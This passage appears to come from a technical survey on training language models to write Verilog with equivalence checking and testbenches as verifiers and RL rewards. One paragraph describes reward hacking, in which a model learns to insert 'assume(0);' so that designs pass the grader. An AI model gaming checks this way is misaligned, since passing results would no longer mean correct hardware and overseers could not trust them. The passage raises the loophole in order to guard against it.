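The best results came from pairing the mismatched questions with DeepSeek-R1's code. The manual review of mismatches found that the question was usually wrong about the original code but that DeepSeek-R1 had followed the question, so replacing the original code with DeepSeek-R1's often produces a consistent pair. These examples also tend to involve longer designs and more sequential circuits. A failed check may therefore be a reason to replace the code in a training pair rather than discard the pair.

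Rajabi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B twice on the same 10,893 verified designs, once with the original instructions and once with the rewritten specifications. Using the rewritten specifications raised pass@1 from 39.4% to 44.7% on VerilogEval and from 31.2% to 41.6% on RTLLM. The model scored 35.0% on RTLLM before any training, so training with the original instructions may have made it worse.

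Counterexamples can also confirm that a deliberately wrong training example is wrong. Rajabi and colleagues changed one fact in both a specification and its code, such as making the adder stop at 254 instead of 255. They kept the changed pair only if the checker found an input that distinguished the new code from the old, and only if a model could rebuild the new code from the changed specification. This produced 8,397 near misses, which could help teach a model to notice small differences.

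### Equivalence as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The grader can be a testbench or an equivalence checker.

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates a testbench from each reference design. A program identifies the ports, clock and reset, then simulates the candidate and the reference side by side. Combinational designs receive 100 random sequences of 1,000 inputs. Sequential designs run for 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles, and usually for another 100 with random resets. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the outputs always match and its format is correct, and 0 otherwise.

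Training on about 3,100 problems took 127 hours on 16 graphics processors. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 57.4% to 72.9% on the first version of RTLLM and from 65.2% to 68.8% on VerilogEval. The table compares these testbenches with equivalence checking:

| | CodeV-R1's testbenches | Equivalence checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 15 designs per second with 32 parallel processes | From a fraction of a second to the time limit |
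| Correct designs rejected | 0.3% of references failed against themselves | Depends on the set-up; 64% of *NotSoTiny*'s references failed |
| Wrong designs accepted | 35% of planted errors in sequential circuits | None if the proof is complete and the set-up is sound |
| No verdict | Does not occur | Possible |

DeepSeek-V3 planted the errors, some of which may not have changed the circuits' behavior. DeepSeek-V3's own testbenches missed 60% of the errors and rejected 7.6% of the reference designs.

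The extra time a solver takes depends mostly on how many checks time out. Suppose a training step produces 2,048 answers. Simulating them at 15 per second takes a little over two minutes. With 32 solvers and a limit of 60 seconds per check, the step takes 64 minutes if every check times out. If 5% time out and the rest finish almost immediately, it takes about three minutes. Simulating first would reduce the number of solver calls.

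A bounded check can be weaker than simulation. The timer without a working alarm passes the VeriThoughts check, but a 500-cycle simulation would catch it.

Undecided checks need particular care in training. Many methods score each answer relative to the others for the same question:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Suppose the solver proves two of six answers correct, finds counterexamples for three and times out on one. If the timeout counts as 0, the two correct answers have an advantage of 1.41 and the other four −0.71. Training then discourages the undecided answer as strongly as the wrong ones, even though it may be correct. The model could learn to avoid designs that are hard to prove, such as unusual multipliers. Leaving out the undecided answer gives the correct answers an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong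 ones −0.82, and training neither encourages nor discourages the undecided one.

Training can also teach the model to exploit loopholes in the grader. If a candidate can pass by including `assume(0);`, a few answers that happen to contain this line will earn the full reward, and the model will write it more often.

*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) includes an equivalence check in its reward. An answer that doesn't compile gets no reward, one with correct ports gets part of it, and one that EQY proves equivalent to the reference gets the maximum. The method also trains only on the fifth of the tokens in each answer about which the model was least certain.

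The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.6% pass@1 on the original VerilogEval and 68.9% pass@5 on the first version of RTLLM. CodeV-R1's model, trained with testbenches, scored 69.9% and 86.1% on the same measures. CodeV-R1 also began with a different model and first learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so its higher scores don't show that testbenches make better rewards. Shi and Gao tested several training algorithms but did not compare their reward with one based on simulation, so it is unknown how much the proofs contributed.

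Rewards for whole modules also give no credit to an answer with one wrong output among many correct ones. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) rewards individual signals instead, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on the second version of RTLLM. An equivalence checker could provide similar rewards by comparing each output separately.

### Predicting the result of a check

A language model can estimate how likely a check is to pass before anyone runs it. In *VeriLadder*, GPT-6 Luna grades each instruction from 1 to 5 on whether it agrees with the code, has only one reading, covers all behavior and makes every requirement testable. The average grade predicts whether another model can rebuild the circuit, with an AUC of 0.89. Models succeeded on fewer than 5% of the instructions with an average below 3, and on 69% of those with an average of 4 or more.

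Rajabi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to give the same grades. Its AUC on 300 new instructions rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Such a model could use little compute to select the instructions that need rewriting. It cannot replace the equivalence check, because about three in ten of the highly graded instructions still failed.

### Proofs written by the model

A language model can also write an equivalence proof itself. In *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a circuit in the language Lean, a formal specification, and a proof that their outputs agree for every input sequence and clock cycle. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step of the proof.

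A language model could help prove sequential designs when a solver fails to find the right invariant. For example, the model might identify that a ring of registers always holds 1 shifted by the value of a counter, and Lean could check that claim. A wrong invariant would make the proof fail, so it could not make a faulty design pass.

On 30 VerilogEval problems, Lean accepted 16 proofs when the model wrote everything in one attempt and 19 when it could work step by step and see what remained to be proved. With so few problems, the improvement could be due to chance.

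The accepted proofs don't guarantee correct hardware. In the one-attempt test, only 15 designs passed simulation, so at least one of the 16 designs with accepted proofs failed. The model also wrote the formal specification, and it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. The proof also covers only the Lean description, so it would not catch a fault in the translation to SystemVerilog. Xiong and colleagues therefore check the translated code separately.

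The method is more reliable when a model optimizes an existing design, because the original circuit can serve as the specification. The proof only has to show that the new version behaves the same way.
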